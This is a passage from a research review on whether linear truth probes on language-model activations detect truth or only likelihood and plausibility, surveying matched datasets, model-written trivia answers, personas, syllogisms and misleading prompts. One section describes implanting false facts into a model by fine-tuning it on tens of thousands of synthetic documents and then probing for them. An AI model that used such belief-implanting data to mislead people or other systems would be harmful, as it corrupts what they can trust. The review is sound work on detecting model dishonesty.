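The matched sets have 1,570 sentences for LLaMA-2-7B and 1,602 for OPT-6.7B, compared with 5,472 on the same five topics in the original dataset. Each topic has between 114 sentences (animals, OPT) and 756 (cities, OPT), half of them true. The cities sets are smaller than the original partly because Servedio and colleagues kept only sentences that place a city in a country.

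Matching can also create a new shortcut. Servedio and colleagues found that the models consistently gave certain values low perplexity whatever the subject was. Such values will recur in the false statements, and a probe could learn to associate them with falsehood. Marks and Tegmark's way of drawing countries avoids this problem. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) provides a way to check for such shortcuts, which is to test how well a classifier can predict truth from short word sequences in the statements, without access to activations. On most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, the classifier performed close to chance. Holding out a whole topic also gives some protection, since learning to associate "China" with falsehood doesn't help a probe classify statements about animals.

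### Results on the matched set

The table gives accuracy averaged over the five topics, each left out of training when it was tested. For each model, it shows results from the layer with the highest average.

| Training data | Test data | LLaMA-2-7B, layer 16 | OPT-6.7B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.832 | 0.719 |
| Original | Matched | 0.745 | 0.648 |
| Matched | Matched | 0.769 | 0.640 |

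The probe performs about equally well on the matched test set whichever data it was trained on. Servedio and colleagues conclude from this that probes generalise even when the training and test statements differ in perplexity. They take the result as support for Azaria and Mitchell's hypothesis that hidden states encode factuality.

The other comparison keeps the probe's training data fixed and changes the test. Here accuracy falls by 8.7 points for LLaMA-2-7B and 7.1 for OPT-6.7B. For LLaMA-2-7B, most of the loss comes from three topics:

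| Topic | Original test set | Matched test set |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.917 | 0.894 |
| Inventions | 0.885 | 0.789 |
| Elements | 0.701 | 0.680 |
| Animals | 0.788 | 0.584 |
| Companies | 0.867 | 0.777 |

OPT-6.7B's probe falls to chance on animals (0.508). With only 116 animal sentences, the standard error of an accuracy near 0.58 is about 4.6 points, so even the LLaMA result is less than two standard errors above chance.

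Perplexity can't produce an average of 0.745 on a set where the false statements are often the more probable ones, so the probes trained on the original data must have learned something else. It is harder to tell whether they also rely partly on likelihood. A probe with the score $ay + bL$ and a large $b$ would do badly on the matched set, and retraining it on matched data should help a lot, because $L$ no longer predicts truth there. Retraining helped LLaMA's probe by only 2.5 points and slightly hurt OPT's, which suggests that most of the drop comes from the false statements being harder to classify.

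The difference in training set size weakens that inference. For the test on cities, the LLaMA probe had 4,626 original sentences to learn from but only 896 matched ones, and the smaller set may have hidden a larger benefit from matching. At layer 28 of LLaMA, the probe trained on matched data did worse, averaging 0.609 compared with 0.666 for the probe trained on the original data. Cutting the original training data to the same size would show how much of this difference is due to matching.

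One result does suggest that a probe tracked likelihood. At layer 16 of OPT, the probe trained on the original data correctly classified only 38% of the matched animal sentences. However, this is the lowest of 50 such results across layers, topics and models, and it comes from a set of 114 sentences, so it may be due to chance.

Some of the fall may come from debatable labels. In the true sentence that the crocodile has a habitat of freshwater, random substitution replaced "freshwater" with "various", and the perplexity method replaced it with "grassland/savanna". Some crocodiles live in rivers that cross savanna, so it is debatable whether the second sentence is false. Picking the most believable wrong value makes such cases more likely, and the fall is largest for the animal topic, where an animal can have several habitats. The label is not in doubt for tantalum, where the perplexity method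 replaced the symbol Ta with Tm and random substitution replaced it with Cs.

Unfamiliar text is unlikely to explain the probes' results on the matched set. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) used average perplexity to measure how far reworded statements were from a model's training data, and found that true and false statements became harder to separate as that distance grew. Both true and false statements have lower perplexity in the matched set than in the original, so the probes should have improved if the same pattern held.

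### Answers that the model wrote itself

Templates limit what a matched set can contain, so Servedio and colleagues also built one from models' own answers. They showed each model ten example questions with full-sentence answers, then had it answer questions from the TriviaQA dataset ten times each. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini compared each answer with the reference answer and labelled it correct or incorrect.

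The set includes only answers to questions that the model answered correctly 40% to 60% of the time. For example, LLaMA-2-7B wrote four sentences naming Arthur as Guinevere's husband and three naming Lancelot or another knight. The model wrote every sentence in the set, and correct and incorrect ones are about equally common.

Equal shares make the total probability of the correct answers about equal to that of the incorrect ones, but individual correct and incorrect sentences can still differ in probability. For example, if a model wrote one correct name half the time and five different wrong names a tenth of the time each, the correct name would be five times as probable as any wrong one.

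The probes did badly when Servedio and colleagues trained them on 13 of the 14 quiz websites in the dataset and tested them on the remaining one. Average accuracy was 0.56–0.59 for LLaMA-2-7B, depending on the layer, and 0.56–0.58 for OPT-6.7B. The best result on any website was 0.654. Tuning the cutoff didn't help, and probes trained on the original True-False dataset did no better. On answers to TruthfulQA questions, accuracy was between 0.48 and 0.54. A lack of data doesn't explain the results this time, because each model's TriviaQA set has about 5,000 sentences, three times as many as the matched template set. Servedio and colleagues conclude that the results partly contradict Azaria and Mitchell.

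### Likelihood, uncertain knowledge or label noise

Likelihood alone can't explain these low scores, because LLaMA's probe still reached 0.769 on the template set, which also removes the advantage of likelihood. The argument is weaker for OPT-6.7B, where the gap between the two sets is only about six points.

Uncertain knowledge is a better candidate, because selecting questions that a model gets right half the time does the opposite of step 3. A model guessing between two names would produce the same mix of right and wrong answers that Servedio and colleagues interpret as knowledge combined with a tendency to hallucinate. Suppose LLaMA's probe is 77% accurate when the model knows the answer and 50% accurate when the model is guessing. The probe's 59.4% accuracy at layer 16 would then mean that the model knew the answers to about 35% of the questions.

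Models sometimes give wrong answers despite having the relevant knowledge. *HACK* (2025) looks for cases in which a separate test indicates that a model knows the correct answer, but the model gives a wrong one with high certainty in response to a natural prompt. Splitting the trivia questions by such a test would show whether the probes fail only where the model lacks the knowledge.

Label noise would have to be severe to explain the result by itself. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the test labels are wrong at random, a probe with true accuracy $a$ appears to have an accuracy of

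$$a - \varepsilon(2a - 1).$$

A drop from 0.769 to 0.594 requires $\varepsilon \approx 0.33$. Errors in the training labels would lower the figure further, but a judge that can see the reference answer is unlikely to be wrong close to a third of the time.

Label errors can also make a probe look better than it is. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) first labelled model-written conclusions by matching keywords. These labels depended partly on the wording, so anything that encoded the wording could predict them. Probes on the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.856 in a transfer test, about the same as a baseline that used only ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and format (0.870). With stricter labels from two independent language models, the baseline rose to 0.947 and the probes fell to 0.818.

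Wording seems to matter in the trivia data as well. LLaMA's probe scored "Roquefort cheese is made from sheep's milk" at 0.794, but scored the same fact at only 0.488 when the sentence began with "The milk of sheep". The false version with cow's milk scored 0.851. For South Korea's first Grand Prix, the probe gave 0.305 to the correct year, 2010, and 0.291 and 0.182 to two wrong years. It labelled all three as false, but scored the correct year highest. A single cutoff for all questions can't fix this, because the scores may shift from question to question.

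### Comparing answers to the same question

Ranking the answers within each question avoids that problem. It also rules out question difficulty as an explanation, because the difficulty is the same for every answer being compared.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) did this for about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if the model had never produced it. They then paired correct answers with incorrect ones and measured the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. This works like an AUROC computed within one question.

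Gekhman and colleagues compared how well a linear probe and likelihood ranked the answers, rather than matching the answers for likelihood. The probe outperformed the answer's probability, that probability normalised for length, and the model's own judgement of whether the answer was correct, for all three models on all four kinds of question. Its average relative advantage over the best of these alternatives was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B.

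In one example, the question is which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW has an engine with a similar name. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. The probe, however, ranked both correct answers ("Volvo Buses" and "Volvo") above all four wrong ones. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts.

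A likelihood probe could hardly do this. Likelihood was even a useful cue in the training data, because the correct examples were the model's top answers and the incorrect ones were sampled randomly at a high temperature, which makes improbable answers more common. One weakness is that the added answers come from the dataset, not the model, so the probe might respond to any difference in style between them and the sampled answers.

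Gekhman and colleagues also trained mostly on questions that the model had answered correctly, so that its activations were likely to contain the truth. Servedio and colleagues trained on questions where the model was wrong half the time. This difference, the newer models and the different scoring could each explain some of the gap between the two studies' results.

Two studies of longer outputs give mixed results. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) applied a probe to the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning about logic puzzles, before the model had stated an answer. Across questions, the probe predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the log-probability of the tokens. On a further 1,164 questions, log-probability combined with simple features of the question did about as well as the probe, so question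 difficulty could explain much of the first result. Difficulty can't explain differences between attempts at the same question, and the probe scored the correct attempt higher in 74% of 73 such pairs (standard error about 5 points). A language model fine-tuned to read the same text did about as well as the probe, so the information was at least partly visible in the words.

*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) found little advantage for probes on computer code. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the AUROC was 0.677 for the probe and 0.703 for the log-probability of the code. For DiffuCoder, tested on only 19 problems, it was 0.842 for the probe and 0.838 for the best confidence measure. A probe that succeeds on facts therefore may not beat likelihood on other tasks.

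Some existing benchmarks come close to matching true and false answers in likelihood, though they weren't designed to. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 ways of detecting hallucinations with Llama-3.3-70B. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.56 on all six datasets, where 0.5 is chance. A linear version of Azaria and Mitchell's probe reached 0.75 on TruthfulQA and 0.91 on HaluBench, a set of question-answering tasks, but only 0.46 on RAGTruth, where the model answers from source documents.

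Token probabilities and wording could both still explain part of the HaluBench result. Two classes can have equal average log-probabilities but differ in how those log-probabilities are spread over the tokens. A classifier that used several statistics of the same log-probabilities, including their minimum, variance and slope over the answer, reached 0.76. A baseline that compared only the wording of the answers reached 0.77.

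### Matching more tightly

Von Klinski and colleagues later reversed the relation between truth and likelihood instead of matching true and false statements in likelihood. A researcher who wants to match them more strictly than Servedio and colleagues did can borrow methods from medicine and social science that pair treated people with similar untreated people.

The simplest change is a limit that works in both directions. For a true word $w^+$ after the opening $c$, accept a false word $w^-$ only if

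$$\left|\log p(w^- \mid c) - \log p(w^+ \mid c)\right| \le \delta.$$

Statisticians call $\delta$ a caliper, and *Asymptotics of Caliper Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects* (2023) traces the idea to a 1973 paper by Cochran and Rubin. If several words qualify, the researcher takes the one closest in likelihood.

A smaller caliper gives closer matches but fewer of them. Take the earlier example in which the true word's log-probability exceeds the false word's by 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5. If the gaps are normally distributed and independent, the share of facts with at least one acceptable false word is:

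| False words available per fact | $\delta = 0.5$ | $\delta = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% |
| 10 | 20% | 10% |
| 50 | 67% | 42% |

Real losses would probably be larger, because a model that has learned a fact well assigns the true statement a much higher likelihood than any alternative. Properties with few possible values, such as whether an element is solid, liquid or gas, would nearly disappear. The loss also depends on how far apart the likelihoods of true and false statements are before matching. Srey and colleagues' AUROC of about .72 for perplexity in English implies that the averages are only 0.8 standard deviations apart, compared with 3.2 for Marks and Tegmark's cities.

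In medical and social research, the usual caliper is 0.2 standard deviations of the logit of the propensity score. The propensity score is the estimated probability that a person receives the treatment, given their other characteristics. Tightening the caliper improves the match only up to a point. *Propensity Score Matching* (2024) simulated 5,000 samples and found that imbalance increased again at very tight calipers, because the few remaining pairs differed more by chance.

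Researchers could adapt the propensity score to match true statements with false ones. They would train a classifier to predict truth from all the likelihood measures at once, such as perplexity, the deciding word's log-probability and the spread over tokens, and then pair statements with similar scores. This would address the problem with average log-probability on HaluBench. The classifier could also use length and word frequency.

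After matching, the researcher has to check the balance. *Matching Methods for Causal Inference* (2010) recommends the standardised difference in means,

$$d = \frac{\bar{L}^+ - \bar{L}^-}{s},$$

where $\bar{L}^+$ and $\bar{L}^-$ are the average log-probabilities of the true and false statements and $s$ is their standard deviation. It warns against significance tests, which can suggest better balance simply because matching has shrunk the sample. For example, a difference of $d = 0.2$ is highly significant with 1,000 statements in each class ($t = 4.5$) but not with 100 ($t = 1.4$), although the imbalance is the same.

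For probes, the AUROC of likelihood itself is easier to interpret than the standardized mean difference $d$. If the log-probabilities of true and false statements are normally distributed with equal spread, this AUROC equals $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so $d = 0.1$ gives 0.53. Likelihood should also be compared within each pair. If every true word had a log-probability 0.1 higher than its false partner, and the standard deviation were 2.5, $d$ would be only 0.04, but the true word would be more probable in every pair. The true statement should be the more probable one in about half of the pairs.

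Researchers can recover some of the lost sample by relaxing the matching rules. They can match a true statement about one subject with a false one about another, but the two statements then no longer share an opening. They can also reuse the same false statement for several true ones, but this brings back the problem of recurring values. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how models represent word categories, drew control words from the same frequency and length bins as its test words, and relaxed the match when a bin was empty. *Text and Causal Inference* (2020) warns that results can depend on matching choices such as the caliper and the number of controls per item, so it makes sense to repeat the test with several settings.

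The remaining problem, which is harder to avoid, is that a tight match on the deciding word keeps only the facts for which the model assigns some wrong word about the same probability as the right one. Many of these will be facts that the model never learned, and even a perfect truth probe would fail on them. So a high score on a tightly matched set is strong evidence that the probe isn't tracking likelihood, but a low score may only mean that the model never learned the facts. Servedio and colleagues' rank filter doesn't solve this, because it estimates what the model has learned from the same perplexities that the method then equalises. A separate test would be better, such as asking the model about each fact in several other wordings and keeping the facts it usually gets right.

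## Plausible falsehoods and improbable truths

Researchers can also choose statements for their content or wording, without matching likelihoods numerically. The results of Lepori and colleagues suggest that true and false statements in likelihood-matched sets may still differ in plausibility, and this approach addresses that problem.

Crossing truth with plausibility gives four kinds of statement:

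| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | Water expands when it freezes. | The University of Oxford is older than the Aztec Empire. |
| **False** | Ostriches bury their heads in the sand. | The zebra uses flying for locomotion. |

Most datasets for truth probes consist mainly of plausible truths and implausible falsehoods. The earlier probe score, $ay + bL$, can show what plausible falsehoods and implausible truths add if $L$ is now $+1$ for plausible statements and $-1$ for implausible ones.

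| True statements | False statements | Gap in score | Gap if $a=1$, $b=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Implausible | $2a + 2b$ | 6 |
| Plausible | Plausible | $2a$ | 2 |
| Implausible | Plausible | $2a - 2b$ | −2 |

The probe in the last column relies twice as much on plausibility as on truth. It still ranks plausible truths above plausible falsehoods, because they are equally plausible and truth contributes something to the score. It ranks falsehoods above truths only when the truths are implausible and the falsehoods are plausible. Replacing implausible falsehoods with plausible ones therefore shows whether truth contributes to the score at all, but showing whether truth outweighs plausibility also requires implausible truths.

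Some implausible falsehoods describe something impossible. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) reports that a model represents falsehood and impossibility differently. A probe trained on sentences like the zebra example could therefore learn to detect impossibility, and would then miss falsehoods that describe something possible.

### Errors that fit the subject

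When a model writes a plausible falsehood, the wrong answer often has a real connection to the subject. "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago" is false, but Obama and Chicago appear together in a lot of text. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes can detect such errors.

They gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 prompts about the parents, spouses and birth dates of people in Wikidata. To sort the wrong answers, they blocked attention to the person's name, so that later tokens could no longer draw on information about that person. They then measured how far this changed the model's output distribution from $P$ to $Q$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

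$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w P(w)\log\frac{P(w)}{M(w)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w Q(w)\log\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

The divergence is zero if blocking changes nothing. A wrong answer counts as an associated error if its divergence is above the average for correct answers, and as an unassociated error otherwise. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors.

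Cheang and colleagues trained separate probes to distinguish correct answers from each kind of error, using 1,000 answers per class for training and 200 for testing. The table gives AUROCs averaged over five random splits.

| Input to the detector | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
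| Attention to the person's name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |

Associated errors were significantly harder to detect with every method. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the drop from 0.93 to 0.69 means the distance between the class averages shrinks to about a third. A test on all of LLaMA's errors would partly hide this problem, because only 16% of them were associated.

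Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, rather than whether the answer is true. The results for unassociated errors fit this conclusion. Among the people with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated errors, compared with 34% among those with the most. Page views alone detected these errors with an AUROC of 0.87. A probe can therefore do well just by detecting that the model knows little about someone.

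The probability of the answer did not help identify associated errors, yet the best probe still scored 0.69 for LLaMA and 0.63 for Mistral, so something else must have contributed. It could be a weak truth signal, or it could be an effect of the sorting rule. Every associated error depends on the person's name more than the average correct answer does, while many correct answers depend on it less. A probe trained on this comparison could gain accuracy by treating unusually strong dependence as a sign of error. Restricting the correct answers to those above the same threshold would remove this cue.

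Training the whole model had the same problem. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA to refuse questions it had answered wrongly and keep its correct answers. It refused 82% of new questions of the same kind when trained on unassociated errors, but only 33% when trained on associated errors.

### False facts added by training

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) wrote 24 false facts in four tiers of plausibility and trained models to accept them.

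| Tier | Example |
|---|---|
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law. |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. |
| Event before the end of the training data | Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022. |
| Event after the end of the training data | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025. |

For each fact, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true. Slocum and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

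An ordinary truth probe, trained on general-knowledge questions, usually labelled the new claim as true and the fact it replaced as false. The main exceptions were egregious claims. Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test, which they call adversarial probing, on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They trained 20 false facts and 20 true ones into a single model, and also used 20 facts they had not trained into it. They then fitted a probe on 59 of these 60 topics to classify the remaining one. Because the probe was fitted on labelled examples of implanted falsehoods, it could use any direction that set them apart from truths. It detected most of the false facts but missed all the events after the end of the model's training data and three of the five events before it.

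The failures on events after the end of the training data are weak evidence about truth probes, because the original model had no information about these events and its activations could not reveal that the claims were false. Slocum and colleagues had also picked surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, so the false claim that the event never happened was often more plausible than the truth. This tier therefore pairs plausible falsehoods with improbable truths, but the model cannot know which is which. The three missed events from before the end of the training data are better evidence, though three is a very small sample.

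It is also unclear which label the probe should have given the new claim. If training changed what the model treats as true, a probe that labels the claim true is correct about the model, even though the claim is false. Training also makes the claim more probable, so the experiment changes belief and likelihood together. The results for the egregious claims separate the two slightly. The ordinary probe still labeled these claims false after the model had been trained on 40,000 documents asserting them, which suggests that its output doesn't simply depend on how often a claim appeared in training. However, the claims may still have been less probable than the facts they contradicted.

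Likelihood predicted which facts the model would accept. Slocum and colleagues took the log-probability that the original model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. This log-probability accounted for about 60% of the variation between facts on most measures of the trained model's behaviour. The model's own plausibility ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, were weaker predictors.

Slocum and colleagues also examined one adversarial probe with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into more interpretable features. Besides features related to truth, the probe used features for "normalness", such as whether text is statistically typical, and treated features for hypothetical scenarios as evidence against a statement. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and they suspect that the probe used this difference. So even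 where the probe caught a false fact, it may have done so partly by detecting that the fact was unusual.

### Beliefs of earlier periods

Abandoned theories are another source of plausible falsehoods. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black crossed whether a statement is true today with whether it was accepted in a historical figure's time. For example, "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" is false, but Darwin's contemporaries accepted it. The paper mainly studies persona prompts and character training, but its statements also test the truth probe.

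A probe trained to separate falsehoods that people in a period accepted from those they rejected was 95.2% accurate. Its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth probe's (cosine −0.003). On average, the truth probe scored accepted falsehoods no higher than rejected ones (−1.10 versus −0.97), while statements that were accepted then and are true today scored +0.41.

Two probes' scores are more informative than the cosine between their weight vectors, because probes with perpendicular weights can still give correlated scores. The covariance between the scores is $\boldsymbol{\theta}_1^T \boldsymbol{\Sigma}\, \boldsymbol{\theta}_2$, where $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ is the covariance of the activations, and perpendicular weights make this zero only for some forms of $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$.

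The fourth group contains truths that people of the period would have rejected, such as germ theory for someone who lived before the 1850s. Without a persona, the truth probe scored these 0.24 lower than truths that people of the period accepted, but the difference was not significant ($p = 0.15$). The two groups covered different topics, which makes the comparison less reliable.

All of this supports the truth probe, but acceptance in 1882 is not the same as likelihood under a modern model. Recent texts often mention the aether to say that it doesn't exist. A modern model may assign a falsehood accepted in 1882 no more probability than one rejected then, and germ theory is hardly improbable today. Log-probabilities for the four groups would show how far the design separates truth from likelihood.

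### Popular misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (2021) introduced a benchmark of 817 questions in 38 categories, written so that false answers often repeat popular misconceptions. The best model at the time, a version of GPT-3, gave false but informative answers to 42% of the questions, compared with 6% for people. Larger models were less truthful, as one would expect if they had learned the misconceptions better.

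A 2024 forum post reported using this benchmark to check about 1,500 linear probes for Llama-2-13B-chat, trained with eight methods on 18 datasets. Among the probes that generalised well to other datasets, 94.6% appeared to measure something more than likelihood, though many of them did worse than prompting the model. In a discussion of the test, someone objected that TruthfulQA might separate truth from likelihood but not from what people believe. Well-informed people also accept the answers it marks as true, so a probe that tracked accepted opinion could pass.

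Likelihood may also be a better guide to truth on TruthfulQA than the test assumed. *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) adapts a principle from survey research that favours answers more common than expected. Choosing answers this way improved accuracy by up to 24 percentage points, although not in every category. A probe that beats plain likelihood could therefore be detecting an adjusted form of likelihood. The benchmark's misconceptions may also have lost some of their advantage in likelihood. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests of Llama-3.3-70B, average log-probability performed close to chance at identifying the true answers, but it should perform well below chance if the false answers are likelier.

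Wording can also reveal which answer is true. The true answer to a question about a myth is often a denial, such as "No, the Great Wall is not visible from the Moon", while the false answer asserts the myth. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) tries to remove such cues by rewriting the answers. Its instructions require false answers to include a negation, but not of the misconception itself, because denying the myth would make the answer true. A probe that succeeds only on the original wording may have learned to recognise denials.

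### Truths that sound false

Few collections of surprising but true statements seem to exist, and they serve other purposes. One comes from *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), an experiment on how groups of language models reach agreement. It contains 15 facts, 15 common myths and 15 uncertain claims. The facts include the statement about Oxford and the Aztec Empire. Others are that wombats produce cube-shaped droppings and that Cleopatra lived closer in time to the first Moon landing than to the construction of the Great Pyramid.

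Comparing these facts with the myths would come close to the most demanding test in the table of score gaps, but the list is too short, since with 15 statements in each class, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.11. Some of the facts also aren't surprising, such as water expanding when it freezes.

A model may assign a fairly high probability to a fact that surprises people. People repeat that octopuses have three hearts because it is surprising, so the sentence is common in text. Researchers therefore need to check a set of improbable truths against the probed model's own log-probabilities.

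Date comparisons would be a good starting point, because reversing a true one makes it false. "The Aztec Empire is older than the University of Oxford" is false, but it sounds more believable than the true statement, which uses the same words. Researchers could generate many such pairs from a database of dates and keep those where the model assigns the false order a higher probability. They could then ask the model for each date separately and drop the pairs where it gets one wrong. This would avoid the main problem with tight likelihood matching, which tends to select facts the model never learned.

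### Truths in improbable wording

Changing a statement's form is an easier way to make a truth improbable. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller and colleagues added typos and stray punctuation to statements, rearranged them into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, and translated them into French and Spanish. They applied each change to both true and false statements, and trained and tested new probes on the altered versions. Training only on clean text therefore can't explain a low score.

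On the original True-False statements, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B had AUROCs of at least 0.96. AUROC fell as average perplexity rose, with a slope of −0.43 for a linear probe. Asking the model whether each statement was true gave a steeper slope of −0.64. The steepest slope for this model was −1.76, for a nonlinear probe on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions.

The sizes of these slopes are uncertain. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor equals the correlation, which can't be lower than −1. Another comparison in the same paper, also with a nonlinear probe for this model on MMLU, gives a slope of −.53. The decline itself is better supported, because it appeared in all four model families and on all four datasets.

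Perplexity doesn't fully explain the drops in AUROC. Translating the statements hardly changed their perplexity but lowered AUROC more than that change would predict. Adding negation changed neither perplexity nor the nonlinear probe's AUROC. This result differs from the earlier failures on negated statements because Haller and colleagues retrained the probe on the negated versions.

In these experiments, likelihood is a moderator, meaning that it changes the strength of the relationship between the probe's score and truth. It is not a rival explanation of what the probe detects, because perplexity rises for true and false statements together and so can't distinguish them.

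The decline with typos is also compatible with either a likelihood probe or a truth probe. Suppose that the log-probability of true statements is on average 5 higher than that of false ones, with a standard deviation of 2.5 in each class. A pure likelihood probe would have an AUROC of 0.92. If typos lower every log-probability by exactly 20, its AUROC stays the same after retraining. If they also add random variation with a standard deviation of 5, its AUROC falls to 0.74. A truth probe's AUROC could fall by the same amount if typos made it harder for the model to identify the fact.

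Researchers could test what the probe detects by applying these alterations to only one class of statements. They would train a probe on clean statements and then compare its scores for misspelled truths and clean falsehoods. A likelihood probe should rank many of the misspelled truths below the falsehoods, while a truth probe should still rank most of them above. Researchers would also need misspelled falsehoods as a control, since the probe might lower its score for any statement with typos.

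### Logical validity crossed with plausibility

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tests all four combinations of validity and plausibility using syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; therefore some dogs are cats" is valid, although its conclusion is false.

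In this study, "plausible" means that the conclusion is true in the real world. Truth is therefore the nuisance factor, and validity takes the role that truth has elsewhere. The 1,280 arguments cover all 64 combinations of premises, and half have plausible conclusions. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-32B classified validity correctly when it answered without reasoning first.

| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
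|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | 100.0% | 60.9% |
| **Invalid** | 67.5% | 98.0% |

The model was almost perfect when validity and plausibility agreed and made most of its errors when they didn't. A test set with only the agreeing cases would not have revealed the problem. Bertolazzi and colleagues call the average of the two drops in accuracy (39.1 and 30.5 percentage points) the content effect. It was 0.348, and it fell to 0.096 when the model reasoned step by step.

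They then computed a direction for validity and one for plausibility from differences between class means. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the average cosine between the two directions was .53 to .64, although the paper elsewhere gives the lower end as .48. Two control directions, for harmlessness and for whether one category contains another, had cosines with validity between −.17 and .13. Adding the plausibility direction to late layers changed the models' judgements of validity, and adding the validity direction changed their judgements of plausibility. Across models and prompts, a higher cosine was associated with a larger content effect.

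Some of this similarity arises because Bertolazzi and colleagues grouped arguments by the model's answers instead of the correct ones. They wanted to study what the model itself treats as valid, but its answers are biased towards plausible conclusions. The accuracies above, with 42% of the arguments valid, imply that about 70% of the arguments Qwen2.5-32B classified as valid had plausible conclusions, compared with about 35% of those it classified as invalid. The validity direction therefore contains part of the plausibility difference. This can't be the whole explanation, because step-by-step reasoning greatly reduced the bias in the answers without significantly changing the cosine.

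The similarity might also reflect a general tendency to answer positively. Bertolazzi and colleagues took the activations just before the model's answer, and "valid" and "true" are both positive answers. Choosing between a broader and a narrower category doesn't control for this tendency well, because neither answer is positive.

Using the correct labels and weighting the four groups equally would remove the built-in overlap. Researchers could similarly balance a mass-mean truth probe by training it on equal numbers of each kind of statement. Any constant effect of plausibility on the activations would then cancel out, as the effect of association does when affirmative and negated statements are combined.

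## Contexts that make the false answer the likely one

Typos and odd word order make a true statement improbable by changing how it is written. Researchers can also make a true answer improbable by changing only the text before the question and its possible answers. A model would normally answer "Yes" to "Is 11 a prime number?", but "No" may become more likely after a long run of wrong answers.

*Overthinking the Truth* (2023) reports this effect for GPT-J, using prompts with up to 40 wrongly labelled example questions before each test question. The wrong labels lowered accuracy, and the gap in accuracy between these prompts and correctly labelled ones tended to widen as the number of examples grew. Taking the answer from an earlier layer was more accurate than running the whole model. Middle layers can therefore still favour the right answer when the output doesn't, and a truth probe might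 be able to detect this.

### A scoring rule that rewards wrong answers

Von Klinski and colleagues use the effect to test probes. Their prompt is a game with numbered rounds. Each round has a yes-or-no question about a number, the correct answer labeled "Factual assessment", and a reply that the researchers filled in. Only a wrong reply earns a point. In their published example, 14 of the 16 completed rounds have wrong replies. In round 17, they insert "Yes" in one copy of the prompt and "No" in another, then compare the probe's scores for the two.

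The set has 100 such pairs, and the false reply was more probable in every one. The average gap in log-likelihood was 4.4, which makes the false reply about 80 times as probable. A probe that tracks only likelihood should therefore have an AUROC near 0, while a probe that tracks truth should have an AUROC near 1.

A probe could also do well on this set without detecting truth. The correct answer appears in the prompt one line above the reply, so the probe only needs to detect whether the two match. The game also changes only the answer's probability in context. In ordinary text, 11 and "prime" are still associated, so a probe that tracks such associations would also rank the true reply higher. Negated statements reverse the association, so the two designs complement each other.

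### Personas and formatting rules

The largest dataset that von Klinski and colleagues built has 8,916 replies from three models to 1,486 questions. Each model answers every question twice, once with the standard instruction to be a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 personas who deny established facts. As a "staunch conspiracy theorist", for example, the model replies that the government faked the Moon landing.

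If each reply stays with its own prompt, a probe can separate true replies from false ones by detecting the persona. Log-likelihood would also separate them fairly well, because it was higher for the true reply in 83% of pairs. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also insert both replies under the persona prompt. A probe then can't use the prompt to tell the replies apart, and the false reply is the one the model would write under that prompt.

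They infer from this that the false reply is also more probable, but they report likelihoods only for the original arrangement. The inference is reasonable but not guaranteed, because the model picked the most probable token at each step, which doesn't always produce the most probable sentence. The two replies also differ in tone, with the conspiracy theorist writing "It's obvious that" where the assistant cites expert consensus.

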